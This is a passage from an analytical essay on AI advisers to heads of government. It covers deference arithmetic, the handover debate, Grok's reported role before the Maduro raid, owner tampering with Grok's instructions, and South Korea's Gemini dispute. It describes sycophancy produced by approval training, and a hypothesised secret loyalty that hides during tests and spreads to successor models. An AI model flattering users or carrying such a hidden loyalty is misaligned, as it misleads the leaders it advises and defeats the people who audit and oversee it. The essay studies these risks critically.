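A leader can accept all of this and still face a practical problem when a system that is usually more accurate than she is disagrees with her. Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose that she is right 70% of the time, the system is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
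|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 595 | 105 |
| Leader wrong | 255 | 45 |

They disagree on 255 + 105 = 360 questions, or 36%. The system is right on 255 of those, or 71%. If she knows only that they disagree, she should follow the system every time. Overriding it at random on half of the disagreements would lower her score from 850 to 775.

To beat the 850 correct answers she would get by always following the system, she has to recognise some of the 105 questions where she is right and it is wrong. Suppose she overrides it on 60% of those, and on 20% of the 255 questions where it is right and she is wrong. She gains 63 correct answers and loses 51, for a total of 862. If she overrides it on only 40% of the 105, she gains 42 and still loses 51, for a total of 841, which is worse than never overriding it. To come out ahead, she must be more than about 2.4 times as likely to override the system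 when it is wrong as when it is right. Relying on her confidence to decide when to override will help only if it distinguishes the two cases that well.

A leader's own judgement is useful even if she always defers to an AI system. When she answers first and the system agrees, the answer is right 93% of the time (595 out of 640). When they disagree, she knows the question deserves more work. She loses this signal if she reads the system's answer before thinking.

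She can also ask other people. If one aide, who is also right 70% of the time and judges independently, agrees with her against the system, the two of them are right in only 49% of such cases. If two such aides agree with her, the three are right in 69% of such cases, and she should override the system. This works only if the aides haven't asked the same system.

Private knowledge is the best reason for a leader to override an AI system's advice. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, gave the example of a formula that predicts that a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Suppose that on one question in ten a leader has information that the system lacks, such as a coalition partner's secret plan to resign. On those questions she is right 95% of the time and the system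 60%. If she would be right 85% of the time by always following the system, overriding it only on those questions would raise her accuracy to 88.5%. She could often get the same benefit by telling the system what she knows, unless the information is too secret to share with it. Leaders can also easily overestimate how often they have such knowledge.

The comparison changes more if the system's aims differ from hers. Suppose it is right 85% of the time by its own standard, but on one question in five the best answer by its standard is the wrong one by hers. Judged by her aims, it is right 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time, barely better than she does alone. If their aims conflict on more than about 21% of questions, she does better without it. A system that aims at economic growth might be excellent at producing it and still give poor advice to a prime minister who cares more about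 which regions benefit.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the 85% figure. There is a track record for economic forecasts and for many legal and administrative questions, but almost none for decisions to go to war. If the leader takes the system's advice, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A system's record on routine questions may also be a poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis, where a single error does more harm than hundreds of small ones.

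Where a record exists, resisting AI advice becomes harder to justify as the systems improve. The next table keeps the leader at 70% and changes only the system.

| System right | They disagree | System right when they disagree | How many times likelier she must be to override it when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 85% | 36% | 71% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 32% | 89% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 30% | 98% | 42 |

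If her own skill also fades from lack of practice, the figures get worse for her. Drift can therefore happen without any weakness of character. If a leader's system keeps improving, deferring to it more each year could be the correct response to the evidence, which is what Altman meant about each individual case.

### What people do in real conversations

People may also defer when doing so is unlikely to improve the decision, as experiments on automation bias suggest. The largest study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", using a method designed to protect users' privacy. The patterns it found included answers that confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting him, and answers that passed firm moral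 judgement on someone the user had described.

Severe disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the sampled conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in total. The rates were much higher for personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude wrote an entire personal message about a matter of values, and the user apparently sent it word for word. This resembles the drafting stage of drift, though in private life. Disempowerment potential became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations that had more of it, so a company that trains its models to please users may make the problem worse.

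The low rate doesn't transfer easily to politics, though it should reassure readers who expect mass surrender to AI. The users were consumers of one company's product, and the study did not single out leaders. It measured the potential for lost independence, so users counted towards the rate whether or not they lost any. A count of severe single conversations could also miss drift altogether, because a leader might have a thousand harmless exchanges about drafts and options and still end up unable to do the work herself. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which shares two authors with the study, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, describes a slow loss of influence that would hardly appear in such a count.

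### Handing decisions over on purpose

Some people think societies should openly give certain decisions to AI, and a dispute about this broke out in November 2026. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often spoken in favour of human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

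The case for delegation, as Mills describes it, starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Likewise, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so causes avoidable deaths and becomes irrational or even unethical. This is the same calculation as the one for deference, except that it counts deaths instead of wrong answers. It is persuasive for driving because crashes are easy to count and nearly everyone agrees that fewer are better, but the results of political decisions are often hard to measure, and people often disagree about which results are better.

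Mills listed earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over where lives and safety are at stake, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

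Amodei wrote in reply the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro, he said the article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes government by AI and compared it to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient: "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He thinks giving AI more freedom to drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is "clearly desirable in many cases", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). But he would slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its own successors without enough human supervision.

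Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover. The remark about safety-critical cases fits Amodei's distinction, since it can refer to tasks such as driving. The economy described in the essay fits less easily, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, although he offered it only as a possibility.

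Amodei's rivals sounded firmer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they use such phrases while selling products that automate more and more work. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic's products. The three men's public positions on whether AI should govern are close.

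For a head of government, governing is hard to separate from completing tasks, because it consists largely of tasks. Drafting a whole budget is a task in the same sense as writing a program, yet it determines which schools get money. Consent would be a better guide to what leaders can delegate to AI. A passenger chooses to get into a self-driving car and can take a different one next time, but a budget or a criminal law binds people who never agreed to the system that produced it. By that test, a minister could hand over the scheduling of road repairs fairly safely, but not the choice of which towns keep their hospitals.

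Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a belief in the AI industry that machines will come to run governments and companies. He discussed it in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views rather than OpenAI's, and in the Harvard lecture it draws on. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share the belief because of "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. A society that handed over its decisions for that reason would be drifting into it more than choosing it, because its people would see no alternative.

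### Judging better and having the right to decide

Much of the dispute conflates the claim that AI will judge better than people with the claim that it should therefore have authority over them. Danaher distinguishes the two using an argument from the philosopher David Estlund about rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund argues that even if some political outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, it doesn't follow that those people should rule. Rulers must be able to justify their decisions in terms that everyone else can understand and accept, and superior knowledge doesn't ensure that they can. The same objection applies if an AI system replaces the experts.

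Altman made a similar distinction about his own medical care. At the Federal Reserve he said that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he did not want to entrust his medical fate to it without a human doctor. That need not be irrational, because a patient can accept that a machine is more accurate and still want to decide, with someone he trusts, how much risk to take for a longer life.

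The blogger Scott Alexander goes furthest in the other direction, suggesting that people who had built a godlike AI, and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), who quotes him in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Her doubt about benevolence concerns how well the AI would judge, and better testing might someday answer it, but no test could substitute for humanity's consent.

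A leader who keeps the right to decide may still lose her judgement, however. Suppose the law reserves every decision for the prime minister, and her system is right 99% of the time. For most of her overrides to fall on wrong advice, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override the system when it is wrong as when it is right, so she will sign almost everything. Kulveit and colleagues describe this outcome, in which people are sovereign in name and still vote, but the important decisions no longer depend on citizens or even on politicians. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any halfway arrangement would last once superintelligence exists. He considers the alternatives to a handover that he has seen either worse or too unstable to survive, and the only plan he knows of that avoids the problem is not to build such systems.

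Short of that, the prime minister in this example would keep some real powers. She could set the system's aims, and the calculation about conflicting aims suggests that this choice matters as much as the system's accuracy. Voters could remove her if they disliked those aims. She could also stop using the system, as long as her government still employed people who could do the work without it.

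## The view that influence passes to whoever controls the system

When a prime minister consults a commercial chatbot, the company behind it has already set some of its aims by choosing the text it learns from, the answers to reward in training and its standing instructions. The company can change most of these without telling her. If she relies on the chatbot, those choices affect what she thinks and does, so the company gains some of the influence that she loses. With drift, by contrast, decisions may pass to a system that nobody is directing.

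On this view, a company can influence leaders without intending to. Even if it trains its model to sound balanced, it has to decide which positions deserve a hearing, and a leader who uses the model inherits that decision. A leader whose trust in a system matches its overall accuracy could also be misled on the few subjects where its owner has a stake. Experimenters have shifted people's opinions with deliberately slanted models, though their subjects were not leaders. Tavares applies the argument to whole countries in a complaint about European politicians and American chatbots. The best-known case involves a single owner, who was apparently present.

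### The president's question about Venezuela

In December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok, returned to the Oval Office for a secret meeting with Donald Trump. TIME magazine revealed the meeting on 1 October 2026, and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. The United States was then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump said were smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall.

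Trump ordered Maduro's capture at 10:46 p.m. on 2 January 2026. More than 150 aircraft took part (Kinnard and Price, 2026, *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*). Troops reached Maduro's compound shortly after 1 a.m. and were flying out over the sea with him and his wife by 3:30 a.m. Celebrations followed, and officials told TIME that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

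On 28 October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok. In the letter, which House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published, they told him to preserve every official question that he or his staff had put to Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity, and every answer, because federal law makes these government property. They objected that he had consulted Grok but not Congress, which has the power to declare war, and that unsecured chatbots put secrets at risk. They also argued that chatbots expose the country to influence from the people who design them. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026) quotes their line about an "unelected oligarch" who may be influencing policy through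 "his AI-generated alter ego".

Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing, by 5 p.m. on 11 November, about the president's use of AI, limits on entering classified information and whether outside companies could see the conversations (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). A White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (Kimmins, 2026, *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). The official neither confirmed nor denied the session with Grok, and didn't say whether conversations with chatbots count as required records.

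No public report since the deadline appears to confirm that the briefing took place. The Democrats could only ask for it, but they won both chambers of Congress in November and will be able to subpoena records and witnesses in the new Congress. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) names Musk among the likely subjects of investigation and reports that Garcia expects to chair the Oversight Committee.

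### Did Grok's answer matter?

*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that no public evidence shows that Grok's answer determined the operation. TIME reported a question, an answer and, some weeks later, an order. Some coverage went further. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Trying to Get Hold of Trump's Grok Conversations*, wrote that Grok "had evidently convinced the president" that people would hail him as a hero.

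Preparations for the raid began long before the conversation with Grok. A small CIA team had been tracking Maduro inside Venezuela since August 2025, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had rehearsed for months and were "set" by early December. The conversation therefore can't be the reason the United States had a plan to seize Maduro.

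Grok's forecast could still have affected the decision to go ahead. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Caine as saying that the force sat ready through Christmas and New Year, waiting for "the right triggers to be met" and for the president's order. A president who was hesitating in those weeks might have found the forecast reassuring. But the timing has other possible explanations. Trump said that bad weather alone delayed the operation by four days.

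To show that the answer decided the matter, investigators would need several things that the public doesn't have:

1. The conversation itself, with its date. The wording would show whether Trump asked an open question or described a plan he liked and invited support for it.
2. Evidence of what he intended beforehand. If he had already settled on the raid, Grok at most confirmed his choice.
3. What his other advisers had told him about the likely reaction. If the intelligence agencies had also predicted celebrations, he would have received the same forecast without Grok.
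4. Signs of a change afterwards, such as an order he had been holding back, or a remark to an aide that gave Grok's answer as a reason.

All this would make a strong circumstantial case, but it wouldn't show for certain what Trump would have done if Grok had predicted riots.

To show that Musk influenced the decision through Grok, one would also have to show that Grok's answer differed from what another company's chatbot would have told the president. It probably didn't differ much, because Maduro's unpopularity was well known. The opposition had published tally sheets from the 2024 election that showed him losing heavily. If Gemini or Claude would have given the same answer, Musk's control over Grok made no difference to it. His opportunity came from being able to meet the president privately with his product at hand, and a friend who brought a pollster would have had much the same opportunity.

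The reported question was also narrow. It covered how Venezuelans would feel, but not how many of them would die, whether the raid was lawful or who would govern afterwards. Venezuela's interior minister later put the death toll at 100. Trump may have asked Grok or his staff about these things too. If he didn't, even an honest answer to the question he did ask could have left him too optimistic about the raid.

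### Why one good forecast proves little

The change in Trump's trust is the part of the story that best supports the worry about owners' influence. He reportedly came to think Grok ingenious after one forecast appeared to come true. If so, his trust grew more than one forecast justified, and some arithmetic shows by how much.

Suppose that a leader considers a new chatbot equally likely to be a good forecaster, right on 85% of questions of a certain kind, or a mediocre one, right on 60%. After one correct answer, the probability that it is good is

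0.85 / (0.85 + 0.60) = 0.59

so it has risen from 50% to only 59%. Ten correct answers in a row would raise it to 97%. If the questions are easy, so that a good forecaster gets 95% of them right and a mediocre one 90%, a single success moves the probability from 50% to 51%, and even ten in a row bring it only to 63%.

The question about Venezuela looks easy. The forecast that "Many Venezuelans would likely celebrate" would be hard to get wrong, because in a country of nearly 30 million people, many could celebrate while many others mourned or hid. It also isn't clear how well the celebrations support the forecast, because Raskin and Garcia describe the people celebrating as exiled Venezuelans in the United States, who are a poor guide to opinion in Caracas.

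Trump also asked questions for hours, and the public has heard how only one of the answers turned out. People tend to remember a striking success and forget the failures. If Grok had predicted an uprising against the Americans and Trump had called off the raid, he would never have found out whether the forecast was wrong.

A good forecast about Maduro's popularity is also very weak evidence of how Grok would answer on subjects that affect Musk's businesses, such as subsidies for electric cars or trade with China. An owner who wanted to steer a leader would be wise to keep the system accurate on nearly everything else, because its accurate answers would lead the leader to trust the slanted ones.

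### How a company can shape the answers

An owner can change what a chatbot tells its users at several stages, and Grok provides examples of most of them.

The first way a company can influence a model is through its training data. A model learns about the world from the text it is trained to predict, so the company can change what it learns by omitting, repeating or rewriting sources. In 2025 Elon Musk vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors. Training a model on the result would be expensive and slow, but it would affect the model's answers on every subject, and outsiders who saw only those answers would have trouble tracing the effects to the rewritten data.

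The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples and ratings of good answers. The company writes the guidelines that define a good answer. If raters mark down answers that call a tax cut unaffordable, the model becomes less likely to produce them, even when no instruction mentions tax. The preference is stored in the billions of numbers that make up the model, so nobody can simply read it.

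Hidden instructions are the quickest route to influence, because a company can edit the system prompt in minutes. In February 2025 a user asked Grok to print its instructions and found one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed this. The instruction was temporary, and Babuschkin blamed it on an employee who had come from OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Even if xAI's explanations are true, they mean that one employee could alter what millions of users read, possibly including a president.

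The February instruction also influenced answers through the choice of sources. When a chatbot searches the web, its answer depends on which pages the search returns and which of them the company lets it use. In July 2025, the Associated Press reported that users had noticed a new version of Grok sometimes looking up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. A leader who asked that version about immigration might have received Musk's opinion without knowing it.

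The most notorious change also came in July 2025. Raskin and Garcia wrote that after Musk altered Grok to stop it giving "politically correct" answers, it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler. They add that Grok attributed this to "Elon's recent tweaks". Grok's explanation is weak evidence that the change was responsible, since a chatbot may be wrong about its own behavior, but the timing is better evidence.

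These episodes show that the people who run Grok were willing to change its answers, in one case to protect the reputations of Musk and Trump, but that they controlled the results poorly. Grok praised Hitler, which Musk presumably did not want. A few days before the instruction about misinformation came to light, Babuschkin had to step in because Grok had answered that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. He called this a "really terrible and bad failure". The phrase "alter ego" implies that Grok reliably expresses Musk's views, but Raskin and Garcia wrote that Musk changed Grok because its factual answers conflicted with his views.

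A milder slant would be more useful to an owner and harder to notice. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that when someone asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet, its answer included arguments often made by people who deny the problem. Most climate scientists would say yes. Nobody outside the company can easily tell whether an instruction, the fine-tuning or the sources caused this, or whether anyone intended it. To a minister who asked the same question before a budget meeting, the answer would read like an ordinary briefing.

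### What the questions give away

A company that hosts a chatbot also receives a leader's questions, which raises a second concern besides control over the answers. The questions can reveal what she is considering before she has told her cabinet. Trump's question about Maduro is an extreme example. Anyone who saw it in December 2025 could have inferred that he was thinking about a capture, weeks before the capture happened.

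Such knowledge is worth money. Raskin and Garcia cite an American soldier whom prosecutors charged with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal. They also note that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. Tesla, his car company, earned $4.7 billion there between April and June 2026, about 17% of its revenue. There is no evidence that Musk or anyone at xAI passed on or profited from what Trump asked. If Musk was beside Trump when he asked the question, Musk learned of it directly and not through the chatbot.

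Most leaders don't deal with the AI company's owner in person, so the record of their conversations on the company's computers matters more. Suppose a trade minister asks a chatbot every evening for help with a negotiation. Someone at the company could work out from her questions which concession she would make last and which argument worries her. A lobbyist or a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for that information. Some companies promise business customers that staff won't read their conversations or train models on them, but a leader using a personal account may not have such a promise. Even with one, hackers or a court order could expose the record.

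A company could also learn from the minister's questions what the minister fears, and shape its next answer to fit. No public evidence suggests that any company has done this to a politician, though chatbots that remember earlier conversations already adapt their answers to each user for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Hidden loyalties

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a much worse possibility. They focus mainly on how a few people could seize a country by using advanced AI in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

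One danger, on this view, is a secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its users but actually advances the interests of one person or a small group. A company's chief executive, a few employees with the right access, or a foreign government that broke into the company could have it built in. The system would behave normally in tests and act on its loyalty only when it mattered. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a disloyal system might also pass its loyalty on to later ones that nobody had tampered with directly.

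An AI adviser secretly loyal to its owner could tilt a leader's decisions his way on the few subjects he cared about, while she remained in charge. It could leave one option off a list, describe a rival company's bid a little less warmly, or overstate the risks of an investigation into its owner. Each answer would be defensible on its own, and the leader might even be pleased with the advice.

There seems to be no public example of a commercial chatbot with a loyalty of this kind, and Grok's history supports the idea only in part. It shows a motive and a willingness to interfere, but the changes were so crude that users noticed them quickly. This is some evidence that a subtle and lasting loyalty is difficult to build, though not strong evidence, because a successful one would not be in the news.

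### Would competition, audits or a government model help?

The most common reply is that leaders can consult competing systems. If Grok slants its answers, a president can ask Gemini, and a company that gets caught loses customers. Competition should work better against an owner's slant than against the mistakes that models have in common, because xAI, Google and Anthropic have different owners, and a slant that serves only one of them should show up as a disagreement between their models. But the leader has to ask more than one system about the question that matters, and she won't if she already considers one of them ingenious. Competition also fails where the companies want the same thing. Every chatbot a leader could ask about how strictly to regulate AI companies, or how to tax them, is made by a company with an interest in the answer.

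Outsiders can also audit the systems. They can repeat a question, changing only the name of a company or politician, and see whether the answer changes. How well this works depends heavily on which subjects they test. Suppose a system gets 90% of ordinary questions right, but its owner has slanted its answers to one question in fifty so that they are always wrong. Its overall accuracy is then 0.98 × 0.90, or 88.2%. An auditor who drew questions at random would have to grade about 2,300 answers for a four-in-five chance of telling that figure from 90%. An auditor who suspected the right subject could find the problem with a handful of questions. Audits should therefore start with the owner's companies, competitors, lawsuits and political friends.

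Even a well-aimed audit applies only to the system the auditor saw. The company can edit the chatbot's instructions the next day, which is one reason Metaxa and Engler want continuous monitoring. A chatbot may also have stored details about its user, so a slant could appear only when the user is a head of government. An auditor with access to the instructions, training data and model would have a better chance of finding such a slant than one who could only ask the chatbot questions, but companies have commercial reasons to refuse that access.

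A government could instead run a model on its own computers. This would keep the leader's questions from the vendor and prevent the vendor from suddenly changing the model's instructions. Unless the government also trained the model, however, the developer's choices of data and fine-tuning would still shape its advice, as would any hidden loyalty they had introduced. Running the model would also give officials the means to slant it towards their department's policy. The leader could have it slanted towards himself, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard as a danger in its own right. A government-run model might suit a prime minister, but an opposition leader would be unwise to use it to prepare attacks on the government.

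The remaining reply is that human advisers have patrons too. Ministers listen to lobbyists, donors and former colleagues who now work for banks. Musk himself had influence without a chatbot when he advised Trump and ran the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting programme. This is a fair correction to anyone who compares Grok with a disinterested civil servant. In one respect a chatbot is easier to check than a lobbyist, because an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times with the names swapped.

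But a leader generally knows who pays a lobbyist and discounts what he tells her, whereas she may not think of a chatbot as working for anyone. A lobbyist also has to win over politicians one at a time, while a change to a popular chatbot reaches a president, the opposition and their staffs at once. These differences make an owner's influence harder to notice than a lobbyist's and potentially much wider, though the Venezuelan case doesn't show that anyone has used such influence.

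Leaders and the owners of AI systems also influence each other. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a deal worth millions of dollars to use Grok. NOTUS's *Trump Denies Speculation He May Cancel Contracts With Elon Musk's AI Company* reports that when Trump's press secretary suggested Trump would not support government contracts with Musk's businesses, Trump replied that he wanted Musk "to THRIVE", though he had the power to decide otherwise. A company that depends on a president's goodwill takes a serious risk if it tries to steer him, because he may find out. It also has a good commercial reason to give him answers he enjoys.

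## The view that AI tells powerful people what they want to hear

The ordinary way of training chatbots pushes them towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot can therefore give a leader answers she likes even if its owner wants nothing from her. On this view, the leader still makes every decision and no company gains influence, but she loses a source of correction, because she consults the chatbot every day and its answers seldom contradict her. Independent judgement includes the ability to revise a conclusion, and few people revise one without hearing an objection to it.

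Niccolò Machiavelli warned about flatterers in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, his handbook for rulers, written around 1513. He wrote that courts are full of them, and that rulers fall for them because people are so pleased with their own affairs. A ruler can protect himself only by showing that the truth doesn't offend him, but if everyone may speak bluntly to him, he loses their respect. Machiavelli therefore advised rulers to pick a few wise advisers and let only them speak the truth, and only about what the ruler asks. The ruler should ask them about everything, listen patiently, decide alone and then keep to his decision. If he finds that someone has held back the truth, he should be angry.

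A chatbot fits part of this scheme well, because it answers when the ruler asks and he can question it at length without losing anyone's respect. But the scheme depends on advisers who will say unwelcome things, and a ruler's anger gives a chatbot no lasting reason to be frank. Machiavelli also thought that good advice comes from the ruler's own wisdom, since an unwise ruler can't reconcile or correct advisers who disagree. He allowed an exception for a ruler who hands everything to a single very able adviser, but expected that adviser to take the state from the ruler before long.

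### "I asked Gemini"

The best-documented case of a leader quoting a chatbot to support his own position comes from South Korea. On 20 October 2026 Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. Heads of investigative agencies had customarily stayed away from such meetings because they may have to investigate the president, his party or his officials. The opposition said Kim's attendance would undermine his agency's independence. The next day Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini", as Yi (2026) recounts in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*.

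The post defended the attendance of both Kim and the head of the Prosecution Service. It cited the constitution, which places executive power in a government headed by the president, and the Government Organization Act, which lets him supervise the central agencies. According to NewsTomato's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026), it also cited a provision that lets the heads of important agencies attend Cabinet meetings and speak about their work if the prime minister designates them. The post called the objection sophistry and said it was unconstitutional.

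It isn't clear from the post how much of this was Gemini's opinion and how much was the president's. Kim Min-ji (2026), in *이기인 "'제미나이가 그러던데요?'⋯李 폰 좀 압수해라*, attributes the charge of unconstitutionality to the chatbot's answer. According to Kim Hee-eun (2026), in *이재명 대통령 'AI 답변' 논란에...오늘 청와대가 밝힌 입장*, the president's office said that this was Lee's own judgement and that he had not copied the answer whole.

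Opposition politicians then asked Gemini too. Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the People Power Party, played about three minutes of a spoken conversation with it at a party meeting. When he asked whether attendance could damage public trust in the fairness and neutrality of investigations, Gemini answered that attendance alone was enough to create the impression that an investigation's independence was in doubt. He also asked whether it should be president instead, and it replied that AI can't govern or make accountable decisions. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked about Lee's criminal trials, which courts had suspended when he took office, and reported the answer "Of course they should resume".

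Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker from the same party, shared an answer warning that presidential supervision could threaten the neutrality of investigators. She accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". In a radio interview reported by Kim Hee-eun, Na added that AI keeps fitting its answers to the leanings of the person asking.

Lee's office replied that he had not asked AI how to govern. "He only checked facts on laws with the AI," said Sung Ki-hong, his senior secretary for public relations. Sung pointed out that Lee had taken the same position at a Cabinet meeting broadcast live on 13 October. Lee said he had cited Gemini to show how the criticism contradicted basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer.

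This defence is persuasive against the charge that Gemini made the decision, since Lee had announced his position eight days before the post. It is a weaker answer to Na, because a president who consults a chatbot after making up his mind, and publishes what it says in his favour, is using it as Machiavelli's rulers used their flatterers. The early date doesn't show whether Lee would have listened if Gemini had disagreed.

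Na's accusation is also unproven. Press accounts quote the answer at length but not the question Lee typed. The questions from Na's side were hardly neutral. Asking whether attendance "could" damage trust makes a yes likely, because almost any appointment or meeting could damage somebody's trust.

In *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*, the reporter Kim Dae-chul (2026) describes asking Gemini a more even-handed question about how to regard the chiefs' attendance in light of the constitution and the Government Organization Act. The first answer set out the arguments for and against. When he restarted Gemini and asked the same question again, the answer was strongly against attendance and included a warning that the practice could disable the investigators' political independence.

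The second answer shows that Gemini could turn against Lee's position without any hint from the person asking. It also suggests that chance could explain the whole exchange. If Gemini's answers favoured each side half the time, at random, a politician who kept asking until he got one he liked would have a 75% chance of getting it within two tries and a 94% chance within four. If everyone posts only the answers they like, the chatbot will seem to the public to agree with whoever is asking, even if it never adapts to anyone. To show sycophancy, someone would have to repeat the question many times for users with opposite views and compare how often the chatbot agrees with each group.

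### A legal question and a question of propriety

The answers seem to contradict each other partly because the politicians asked about different things. The provisions in Lee's post concern whether the agency heads may attend, and as he described them, the heads may do so if the prime minister designates them. Kim Jae-won asked about public trust, which is a question of propriety that no article of the Act settles. The law can permit an unwise practice, so Lee's answer and Kim's could both be right.

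Lee did offer arguments about propriety. He noted that the heads of the forest, fire and coast guard agencies already attended cabinet meetings, and called treating investigators differently a mistaken custom, according to Lee Kang-jin (2026), in *李 “제미나이에 물어보니 위헌적 억지”… 중수청장·공소청장 국무회의 배석 불가론 반박*. The comparison is weak, because the forest agency is unlikely to investigate the president. Lee's stronger argument was that keeping agency chiefs out of public meetings would not ensure neutrality, since a president could pressure an investigator in private. He also promised not to direct individual cases.

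Both sides claimed more than this. A law that permits attendance doesn't make it unconstitutional to oppose attendance, so the harshest charge in Lee's post doesn't follow from the provisions he cited. Na said Gemini had told her that the practice violated constitutional values and was grounds for impeachment. That contradicts Lee's chatbot answer on the law itself, and a legal opinion would settle the disagreement better than a third chatbot answer. Lim (2026) similarly points out in *Stop saying these things about AI*, published in The Korea Herald, that South Korea has ministries that interpret statutes and plenty of constitutional scholars, and that Lee's post gave the impression he had consulted neither first. Lim doubts that Lee really made the decision that way.

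A chatbot can therefore mislead a leader without saying anything false. If Lee asked only about the legal basis, an accurate answer would have left out his critics' main objection. An aide who knew the politics might have told him that the law wasn't the problem. Trump's reported question about Venezuelans' reaction to a raid was similarly narrow.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

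Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each answer a score. Developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users.

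In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they studied. In data on people's choices between answers, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

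Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that people choose the agreeable answer 55 times out of 100 when it competes with a frank one. In the standard model of such choices, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(55 / 45) = 0.20

A common method of training then multiplies the chatbot's own odds of giving the agreeable answer by

e^(0.20 / β)

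where β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time, though people preferred agreement only 55% of the time. Actual training mixes in other signals, such as rewards for accuracy, which can hold this effect back.

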